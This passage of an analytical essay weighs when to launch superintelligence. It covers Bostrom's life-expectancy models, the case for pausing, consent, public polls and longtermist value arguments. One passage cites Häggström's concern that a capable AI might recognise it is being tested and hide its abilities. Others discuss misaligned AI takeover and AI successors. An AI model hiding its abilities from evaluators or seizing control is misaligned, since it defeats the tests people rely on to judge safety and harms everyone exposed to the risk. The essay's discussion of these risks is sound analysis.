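### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

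The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

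(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. This is the earlier break-even rule with years of life in place of numbers of lives.

Just below the limit, the gain in life expectancy comes from a small chance of a very long life. At a 96% risk, a person's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but they will almost certainly die at once.

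### Waiting for the risk to fall

The planner may do better by waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Let p be the risk at launch, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a proportional rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Life expectancy is highest if the planner launches when

m₀(1 − p) = rp + m₁.

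The left side is the harm from a little more delay, which is that a person may die before a launch that would have succeeded. The right side is the benefit, which is a safer launch and the time lived in the meantime. Solving for p gives a launch risk of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table applies this formula to several starting risks.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
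|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The planner waits longest at intermediate rates of progress. When progress is very slow, waiting barely lowers the risk, and when it is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to accept. Even after waiting, she may launch at a high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, she launches after 8.8 years, when it is 32%.

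If a successful launch brought a million years of life instead of 1,400, the wait in this case would fall only from 8.8 years to 8.2, because the planner would have more to lose from a failed launch as well as more to gain from a successful one. Some critics of the paper called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary and expected a longer lifespan to favour immediate launch.

### Discounting, quality of life and the value of extra years

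Bostrom then adds three refinements, starting with a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

The second refinement measures life in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the planner accepts more risk and waits less. But with a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 5% a year, she should wait whenever the risk is above 52%, however good life would become.

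The third refinement makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Bostrom uses the CRRA curve that Jones applied to consumption, but applies it to the amount of life a person gets. He takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics, which makes utility proportional to years of life raised to the power 0.74. In the simple model, without discounting or a change in quality, the arithmetic is

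1 − (40/1,400)^0.74 = 1 − 0.072, or about 93%.

So this refinement alone lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. The next table adds the refinements one at a time, using his formulas. The last two columns assume a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
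| Add a 3% discount rate | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Also make life after success twice as good | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Also set γ at 0.26 | 61% | 9.1 years | 31% |

A γ of 0.26 implies a very high tolerance for the risk of death. Bostrom himself observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would also refuse that bet, but she would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Choices about ordinary lifespans are also weak evidence of how people would value a thousand extra years. If 40 more years were worth half as much to someone as 1,400, the highest risk of death she would accept in the simple model would be 50%.

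Bostrom considers the more extreme view that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. He suspects this view appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might prevent. Even under present conditions, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

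The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose again that every year counts equally and that a 50% risk falls by 5% a year. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch at once. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. A planner who gives priority to the worst off would therefore usually launch earlier than one who counts everyone's gains equally.

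### Moving quickly, then pausing

So far the planner has been able to launch at any time, with safety improving at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed model has two phases. The first lasts until developers can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely.

During the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the real system exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about a year. He expects it to return to roughly its earlier pace for several years after that and eventually become very slow.

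For example, suppose the risk is 40% and safety research lowers it by 5% a year before the system is built, but by half in the first year afterwards. Waiting five years to build the system would reduce the risk to 31%, but about 12% of people now alive would die in the meantime. A one-year pause after building it would reduce the risk to 20%, and only about 2.5% of them would die.

Bostrom summarizes his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If the planner can also speed up the first phase, she often should, because she then reaches the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

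This advice depends on an untested forecast about when safety research will be most productive. It also requires developers to stop when deployment would be most profitable. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals, but he says any such lead is now only a few months.

He expects other kinds of pause to be more dangerous. A government ban could push work into the military or towards less careful countries, and computing power could accumulate during a pause and lead to a sudden leap afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These are reasonable concerns, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so we can't conclude from them that a pause would do more harm than good.

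In another version, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is. She thinks its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and each safety test fails with a probability equal to the risk at the time. Her expected risk starts at 50%. One pass lowers it to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. She can therefore launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after failures.

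In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) gives reasons to doubt such tests. A capable system might recognise that it is being tested and hide its abilities. Testers also have to run the system before they know whether it can manipulate them. Passing would provide little reassurance if the most dangerous systems were the best at passing tests.

### Future generations and the survival of the few

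The most common objection to the paper is that it leaves out future generations. Their full value is a separate question, but even a small concern for them lengthens the wait considerably. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the planner could then wait about 22 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of 16% instead of 32%.

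When critics raised this objection online, Bostrom replied that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in the far future. That may be true, but the example requires only a little weight. Many people now alive also want humanity to continue, and the paper leaves this wish out. It does suggest that old people's concern for their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's concern for their parents and grandparents, but this covers only relatives who are already alive.

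Another objection starts from footnote 21 of the paper, which says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A reader pointed out that, under the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would consider this trade monstrous, even though it slightly increases the total years of life. In a population of 8 billion, the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years between them, compared with the 320 billion that everyone would otherwise have had.

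Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it omits. He also said that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same, and that some egalitarians would object that the certain deaths produce unequal outcomes.

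The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. If future generations count at all, the gamble is also worse than the certain deaths, because survivors could rebuild. This reply is persuasive if we judge the options by their results, but someone who objects to the certain deaths because they involve deliberate killing can still treat the cases differently. Even so, developers who knowingly launched a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than letting technology advance.

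The model also assumes that everyone benefits if the launch succeeds. Suppose only a tenth of people got the longer lives and the rest kept their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, so the limit would still be as high as 77%, even though nine in ten people would take the risk and gain nothing.

A failed launch may also lead to something worse than death. As in Jones's model, the limit would roughly halve, to about 49%, if a failed launch were as bad as a successful one would be good.

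### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison is weaker if the patient might recover without an operation. Suppose people now alive have a probability a of getting the same 1,400 years from ordinary medicine or from more specialised AI. The limit in the simple model then becomes

(1 − a) × 97%,

so a 10% chance lowers it to 87% and a 50% chance lowers it to 49%.

Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, fewer of them would die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than during a ten-year wait today. He also considers the case where mortality falls to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI is available. The best pauses then become only modestly longer at a 3% discount rate, but some become very long at 1.5%.

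Critics complained that Bostrom treats a breakthrough in longevity medicine as a side case instead of including its probability in the main calculation. They also asked why he ignores cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would be a reason to delay superintelligence. But very few people have signed up for cryonics, and longevity research has moved slowly. These facts justify assigning a low probability to a breakthrough, but they don't justify leaving it out of the calculation.

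### Whether people would accept the odds

In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that most people want something quite different from what the model assumes. He thinks they would reject a 1,000-year life if it came with a 95% risk, or even a 1% risk, of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey for this, though Bostrom's remark about the coin toss supports the general point that people are cautious about immediate death.

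People's stated preferences might not match their interests. Bostrom notes that they may misjudge how risky AI is or how good life would be afterwards, and that some may give the answer they think others approve of. People may also care about their grandchildren or about future generations. Häggström replies that it would be paternalism to override what people say they want because a calculation shows that they would gain. He rejects paternalism that exposes everyone to a 95% chance of death, though he isn't against all paternalism.

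The surgery comparison sharpens this disagreement. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon has correctly calculated that it would lengthen her life, but nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone.

### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

Häggström's 2025 paper uses a taxi ride to discuss consent. A bridge is rising, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

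Medical consent gives each patient a veto. If everyone on Earth had a veto over superintelligence, one refusal would stop it, and the same rule would block almost any large project that affects the public. But if nobody has a veto, some people face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström reports that Sven Ove Hansson, who has written on informed consent outside medicine, thinks an arrangement with no right to opt out shouldn't count as informed consent.

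Häggström concludes that the medical standard doesn't fit decisions on this scale. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later essay, he says developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

A majority vote to launch would still expose the minority to a risk they had rejected, while a vote against launching could deny old and sick people their only chance of a longer life, even if they never consented to a ban. Requiring consent to launch but not to refuse is defensible if imposing a new danger is worse than failing to prevent an existing one. It is harder to justify if only people's chances of survival matter.

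Voters would also need a reasonable idea of the risk, and experts disagree about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares its own results with a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, but these people had chosen to attend. If supporters of a launch disagreed this much about the risk, a majority could be another case of Mongin's spurious unanimity.

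Even an agreed limit on extinction risk could allow too much risk in total if developers applied it to each new system separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against allowing that much risk for every release. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. Häggström doesn't give a limit of his own, but he thinks the present risk is well above what he would accept and that developers should have to show otherwise before they deploy a system.

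### What surveys show about public attitudes

Several American polls from September and October 2026 found broad support for slowing AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In the same poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more for the United States, while 23% chose staying ahead of other countries.

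Many respondents also take the risk of extinction seriously. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises a poll of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for Politico, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

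In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Fewer, 48%, supported pausing development to reduce the risks, and 31% wanted it to continue. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw such a risk without supporting a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a YouGov survey. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Many expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the country needed AI to compete.

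These questions measure worry and views about pace, not what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a much longer life. The answers therefore don't show whether the public's limit is closer to Aaronson's 2% or to the figures in Bostrom's tables. The respondents also come from only one country, while Häggström wants the consent of a majority of the world.

The evidence on age is mixed. Bostrom argues that young people should usually prefer a slower pace than old people because they have more time to wait. The AP-NORC poll fits this, since people under 30 expressed more concern about the speed of development than people aged 60 or over. But CBS News found that views of AI didn't closely follow age, and young people may have other reasons for concern, such as their jobs.

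## Gambles over the long-run future with advanced AI

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence counted only people now alive. His earlier work counted everyone who might ever live, and it led him to give overwhelming priority to reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes

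10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

Lowering the chance of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore saves 10⁸ lives in expectation. A planner choosing between that and saving a million people for certain should choose the reduction in risk, which saves a hundred times as many lives in expectation.

This is the most conservative of Bostrom's estimates. If humans settled space, he thinks they could live at least 10³⁴ years between them. If future minds ran on computers, the figure would be at least 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If the planner gives this last estimate only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom describes this as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives. The online essay *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction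 is not astronomically cost-effective?* points out that he understated the multiple, which should be 10²¹.

Following his argument need not be reckless in the way that paying Pascal's mugger is, because the planner may be slightly reducing a large risk. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put existential risk this century at 10–20%. But the argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live. It also assumes that the future will be good, and that humanity will enjoy most of that future if it survives the next danger.

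### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom turns the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He lists four kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity dies out early, survives but never reaches the highest feasible level of technology, reaches that level in a hopelessly flawed way, or reaches it with good prospects but later ruins them.

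To apply the rule, a planner needs only one probability for each option, the chance of an acceptable outcome. But she has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, and that can determine her choice. In the running example, the gamble has a 60% chance of an acceptable outcome. The sure option's chance is 100% if ten billion good lives are acceptable, but zero if ending up with 1% of a possible trillion lives is a drastic loss of potential. Once she has decided what is acceptable, the rule gives her no reason to prefer an excellent future to a barely acceptable one, or an empty world to one full of misery.

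Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case in which following Maxipok leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would make every later period 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government, because only the 1% gain in safety counts under that rule.

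Maxipok would work well if every future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, because all that would matter then is which of the two groups the future fell into. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one. One argument for this is that people eventually run out of selfish uses for wealth, so even those with only a weak wish to do good could spend most of a vast fortune on it.

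Forethought replies that some selfish wishes, such as wanting to live as long as possible, have no limit, and that moral wishes can be mistaken. People might spend the resources of whole galaxies on temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care about it. Different groups could also divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

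### Risk in later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether humanity would last long enough to have 10¹⁶ more lives. In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, each century has the same value and the same extinction risk r. The expected number of future centuries is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 0.1% this comes to 999 centuries, but at 20% it is only four. Thorstad uses 20% because many people who want to prioritise existential risk believe it is about that high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk by 2100 at one in six.

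In this model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f centuries of human life, whatever the risk is. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger reduction is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but it protects a future that would probably be short anyway.

With this model, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction is worth far less. A century on his Earth contains 10⁹ lives, and at a 20% risk, surviving the present century is worth five centuries in expectation, including this one. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is therefore worth

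10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 50 lives,

instead of a hundred million.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. A tiny reduction in total risk could therefore require making every century about 100,000 times safer than many longtermists think this one is. This objection depends on the risk staying high. If humanity would be safe after this century, a 10⁻⁸ reduction in this century's risk would be enough for Bostrom's figure.

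Thorstad also applies his model to a proposed $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Under one model, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that the programme would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of future life. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health charities.

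Future centuries might be much more valuable than this one, with more people living better lives. If the value of the nth century is n² times that of the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries at a constant risk of 20% per century. At a constant risk of 0.2%, the same cut is worth almost 50,000 present centuries. Growth therefore supports Bostrom's conclusion, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

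### A dangerous period that ends

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high now but fall sharply once humanity learns to control its most dangerous technologies. People call this period of high risk the time of perils, following the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in multiples of the present century's value.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
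|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reduction is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect either. He thinks Sagan and Ord, who hope that humanity will become wiser, say too little about how wisdom would make the world thousands of times safer. Another argument is that richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technologies can be dangerous themselves. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.

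He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one authority in control of every other threat. This is a serious omission, because the dangerous period could then last only decades. Much of the risk would also lie in developing the AI itself, so the planner's choice about AI would resemble the standing gamble.

Even someone who thinks Thorstad is probably right should consider the chance that he is wrong. A commenter on the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that academic critics neglect this uncertainty. Suppose the planner is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20%, but gives a 1% chance to its falling to one in a million per century after this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth

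0.02 × (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ 200 centuries.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance. That chance is too large to dismiss like the mugger's promise in Pascal's mugging, but the result depends on a number that nobody can estimate well.

*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a different objection, that preventing extinction makes the worst futures less likely but may mostly shift probability to slightly better ones, such as a world where humanity dies out a few years later. The essay compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is far more likely to be nearby than on Mars. The comparison is weak if the extinction would have been bad luck, because a world that narrowly avoids an asteroid in 2040 has much the same prospects as any other world that reaches 2041. The objection is stronger for dangers that recur, since a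 world that barely escapes one engineered pandemic may soon face another.

### Whether survival is good in expectation

If the long-run future contained more misery than happiness, a larger population would make survival worse. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the long-run future will probably be good. They focus on futures in which humanity or its descendants settle space, because most of the beings who might ever exist would live in those futures. They can't tell whether settlement would be good by extrapolating from the welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals today.

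They rely instead on what future agents will want. These agents will probably care about some of the things we value, or about things we consider neutral. It would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we think is bad. Suppose survival has a 30% chance of leading to flourishing, a 69% chance of a neutral future and a 1% chance of mass misery. With flourishing at 1 and misery at −m, survival is worth 0.3 − 0.01m, which is positive as long as misery is less than 30 times as bad as flourishing is good.

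But suffering can spread without anyone wanting it. People who buy cheap meat seldom want animals to suffer, yet factory farming makes billions of them suffer. Computer minds could likewise suffer if people or other AIs used them for work or experiments, and people might find it harder to sympathise with them than with animals. If the chance of mass misery were 5% instead of 1%, survival would be bad once misery was more than six times as bad as flourishing was good. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering might oppose space settlement even if most settlers would have excellent lives.

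Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider letting later generations with greater moral understanding decide whether to expand into space. Suppose the future is equally likely to hold flourishing, worth 1, or misery on the same scale, worth −1, so that the expected value of survival is zero. If a civilisation heading for misery had an even chance of noticing and choosing not to expand, the expected value would rise to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. However, the societies most likely to cause mass suffering may be the least likely to notice it or care.

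A planner may feel unable to put a reliable number on these possibilities. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good on balance. It finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities. People now alive still have reason to prevent extinction, as Jones's calculations showed, but there are far fewer of them than the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's argument.

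The answer also depends on the planner's view of value. Forethought considers a view that caps how good a future can be, but not how bad. A utopia confined to our solar system would come close to the cap. A civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems, so it could create misery more than 10²² times as bad as that utopia would be good. On this view, even a one-in-10²² chance of such misery would make survival bad in expectation. Pettigrew reached a similar result by weighting risks instead of capping value.

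### AI minds as successors

An AI takeover could kill every human without leaving the universe empty. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, so AI successors could in principle continue it. He sees no reason to think that a future's value depends on belonging to our biological species. Humans could also survive an existential catastrophe. Forethought imagines a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, that keeps humans alive as we keep giant pandas but creates a future of almost no value.

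How likely extinction seems depends on whether these successors count. In an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life will die out this century at well below 1%. He counted AI survivors and found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left none. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. He put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the biosphere this century at about 90% unless governments stopped its development. The two disagreed about how dangerous AI is, but they were also estimating the chances of different outcomes.

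Suppose the 30% chance of extinction in the standing gamble is really a 30% chance of an AI takeover. The next table applies the total view to several possible results.

| After the takeover | Value of the gamble (trillions of good lives) |
|---|---|
| AIs without conscious experience | 0.50 |
| A trillion AI lives, each half as good as a good human life | 0.65 |
| A trillion AI lives as good as good human lives | 0.80 |
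| A trillion bad AI lives | 0.20 |
| 100 trillion bad AI lives | −29.5 |

The last row is a reminder that computers could hold a very large number of minds. Bostrom's estimate for computer minds is 10²⁰ times his estimate for biological humans in space, so AI suffering could outweigh every human life in the calculation, even if the chance that AIs can suffer is small. On a person-affecting view, these differences don't matter if everyone now alive dies in the takeover.

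Forethought points out that someone who cared only about whether civilisation survives would, oddly, have no reason to work on making AI safe, because a civilisation of AIs that had killed everyone would still be a civilisation that humans started.

### Whether successors weaken the case for slowing AI

Longtermists who want to slow AI development often argue that a takeover would destroy an enormous future. But if AIs would replace us and live well, the takeover would destroy much less. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* considers suitable successors very likely if AI causes human extinction. A takeover would still kill everyone alive, but the planner would have to compare two enormous futures, one run by people and one by AIs. If she had no reason to expect either to be better, the long-run effects would cancel out in expectation. Her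 decision would then depend on the effects on people now alive, some of whom might live longer if progress were faster.

The argument succeeds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. Suppose a future run by AIs is worth *a* times as much as one run by people. Lowering the chance of a takeover by δ then gains δ(1 − *a*). A ten-year delay loses ten years of a billion-year future, or 10⁻⁸ of its value. If *a* is 0.9, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than one in ten million. On the total view, slight doubts about our successors are therefore enough to justify a long delay, though the same delay would be a mistake if we were slightly confident that they would do better, with *a* at 1.1.

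There are several reasons to expect a to be below 1. In Tremlett's discussion, David Manheim said the most likely default was an AI without feelings that fills the world with something worthless, since nobody knows how to create sentience. If the chance of this were 50% and the AI's future were otherwise as good as ours, a would be 0.5. An AI with goals that nobody chose might also care less about the welfare of other minds than people do. A supporter of faster development could answer that AIs learn from human writing and might absorb human values from it, but a takeover would be some evidence that the AI didn't share our values.

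A more general reply is that people who stay in control can create happy AI minds themselves. Suppose the AIs' future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as ours, so that a is 1 in expectation. If people could find out which before choosing, they would either keep the human future, worth 1, or create the better one, worth 2. The expected value is 1.5, compared with 1 under a takeover. People might never find out, or might find out and still refuse to create the better future. But waiting preserves the choice, which a takeover would probably remove permanently.

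Because a takeover might leave successors, the planner has a reason to stop treating every takeover as an empty future. To conclude that speed does no long-run harm, she would also need to believe the successors' future would be as good as any people could create with more time.

### How good a surviving future would be

In *Better Futures*, a series written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) asks how much of the possible value humanity would achieve if it avoided catastrophe. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures achieve 10% of the possible value on average, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it by two percentage points, while doubling the average value of surviving futures would raise it by eight.

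Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of outcomes, which people would probably have to aim for deliberately. It treats the value of the future as the product of many factors, such as how people treat animals, how they treat AI minds and how they use the resources of space. Because the factors multiply, one serious failure can remove most of the value from a future that goes well in every other way. Several smaller shortfalls can do the same. With ten factors, a future that scores 80% on each has a value of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the maximum.

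*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that every factor in this model is above zero, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. It adds that with hundreds of factors, an average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the best one's value. Improving the future could then be astronomically more important than surviving. This estimate depends heavily on how many factors there are and whether they multiply. A society that treats animals badly might still be very good for its people, in which case adding up goods and harms would be more accurate than multiplying them.

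People could still live good lives in a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such a future as barren, since our own world without its harms and pains might achieve no more than that. MacAskill once put the expected value of surviving futures at less than 1% of what it could be, though Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that its arguments significantly changed its authors' views.

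In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly the same priority as making survival more likely. He expects improving them to be a larger and more neglected problem, but probably a harder one to make progress on. In Tremlett's discussion, he used the usual figure of $10 million per life to estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them by 0.1 percentage points, whereas almost nobody is trying to ensure that people use distant galaxies well. Other participants doubted that the $10 million figure applies to extinction.

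Mogensen raised a more basic problem in the same discussion, which is that extinction lasts forever but improvements to values and institutions may fade within a few centuries. MacAskill replied that some arrangements could become permanent this century, which he considered quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

Forethought describes two ways the long-run future could be fixed in place. People could give AIs the task of enforcing a constitution. Unlike human officials, AIs can copy themselves exactly, keep backups and check that their goals haven't changed. Or groups could settle different star systems and hold them indefinitely, because distance makes attack difficult. If either is likely, a planner should care about who controls the first very powerful AIs and what they want, even if no existential catastrophe is at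 stake. The AI researcher Tyler John, who admitted he was oversimplifying, called efforts to fix the future long-term power grabs by people with particular values. A planner who makes such an effort needs to be confident that her own values are good enough.

### A safe modest future or a risky vast one

How close a pleasant future comes to the best one depends on whether value grows in proportion to the number of good lives. MacAskill imagines a large, happy and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and lasts five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach, so a planner who adds up lives must value this society at less than 10⁻²² of the best possible future. She would trade it for a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around each of those stars, with extinction otherwise. MacAskill finds this wild and considers it the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism.

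Besides objecting to gambles on tiny probabilities, he thinks it would be problematic to prefer a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large, with a 90% chance of extinction. The table uses rules from earlier sections to compare this gamble with one that has a much larger prize.

| Rule | Safe society | 10% chance of 20 times as much | 10% chance of 10²² times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up lives | 1 | 2 | 10²¹ |
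| Square root of the number of lives | 1 | 0.45 | 10¹⁰ |
| Risk weighting with p² | 1 | 0.2 | 10²⁰ |
| Ceiling, with the safe society halfway to it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A planner who refuses the smaller prize could be following any of the last three rules. If she also refuses the larger one, only the ceiling is consistent with her choices. MacAskill thinks anyone who accepts a ceiling because of such intuitions should set it low enough that the solar-system society is already more than halfway to it.

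With a ceiling that low, most pleasant futures are nearly as good as the best, which makes maxipok look reasonable again. But the ceiling must also be well above the world's current value, or survival would add little. Forethought also doubts that a ceiling can justify maxipok, because bad things could still lower the value of futures in which we survive. If one group builds a paradise and another fills its share of space with suffering, the total could range from slightly good to extremely bad.

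Mogensen suggested a middle position, in which value rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling many times higher than the value of the world today. A planner would then still have strong reason to improve the long-run future. But a planner who sets a higher ceiling has to accept larger gambles. With the earlier curve, 1 − e^(−n/K), she refuses a 10% chance of 20 times as many lives only if K is less than about 12 times the number of lives in the safe society.

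Adding up lives is therefore the simplest way to make flourishing much more important than survival, but it also commits the planner to gambling away a secure utopia. MacAskill acknowledges this difficulty, and says that views on which extra lives matter less are also very problematic and that he has no positive view he is excited about.
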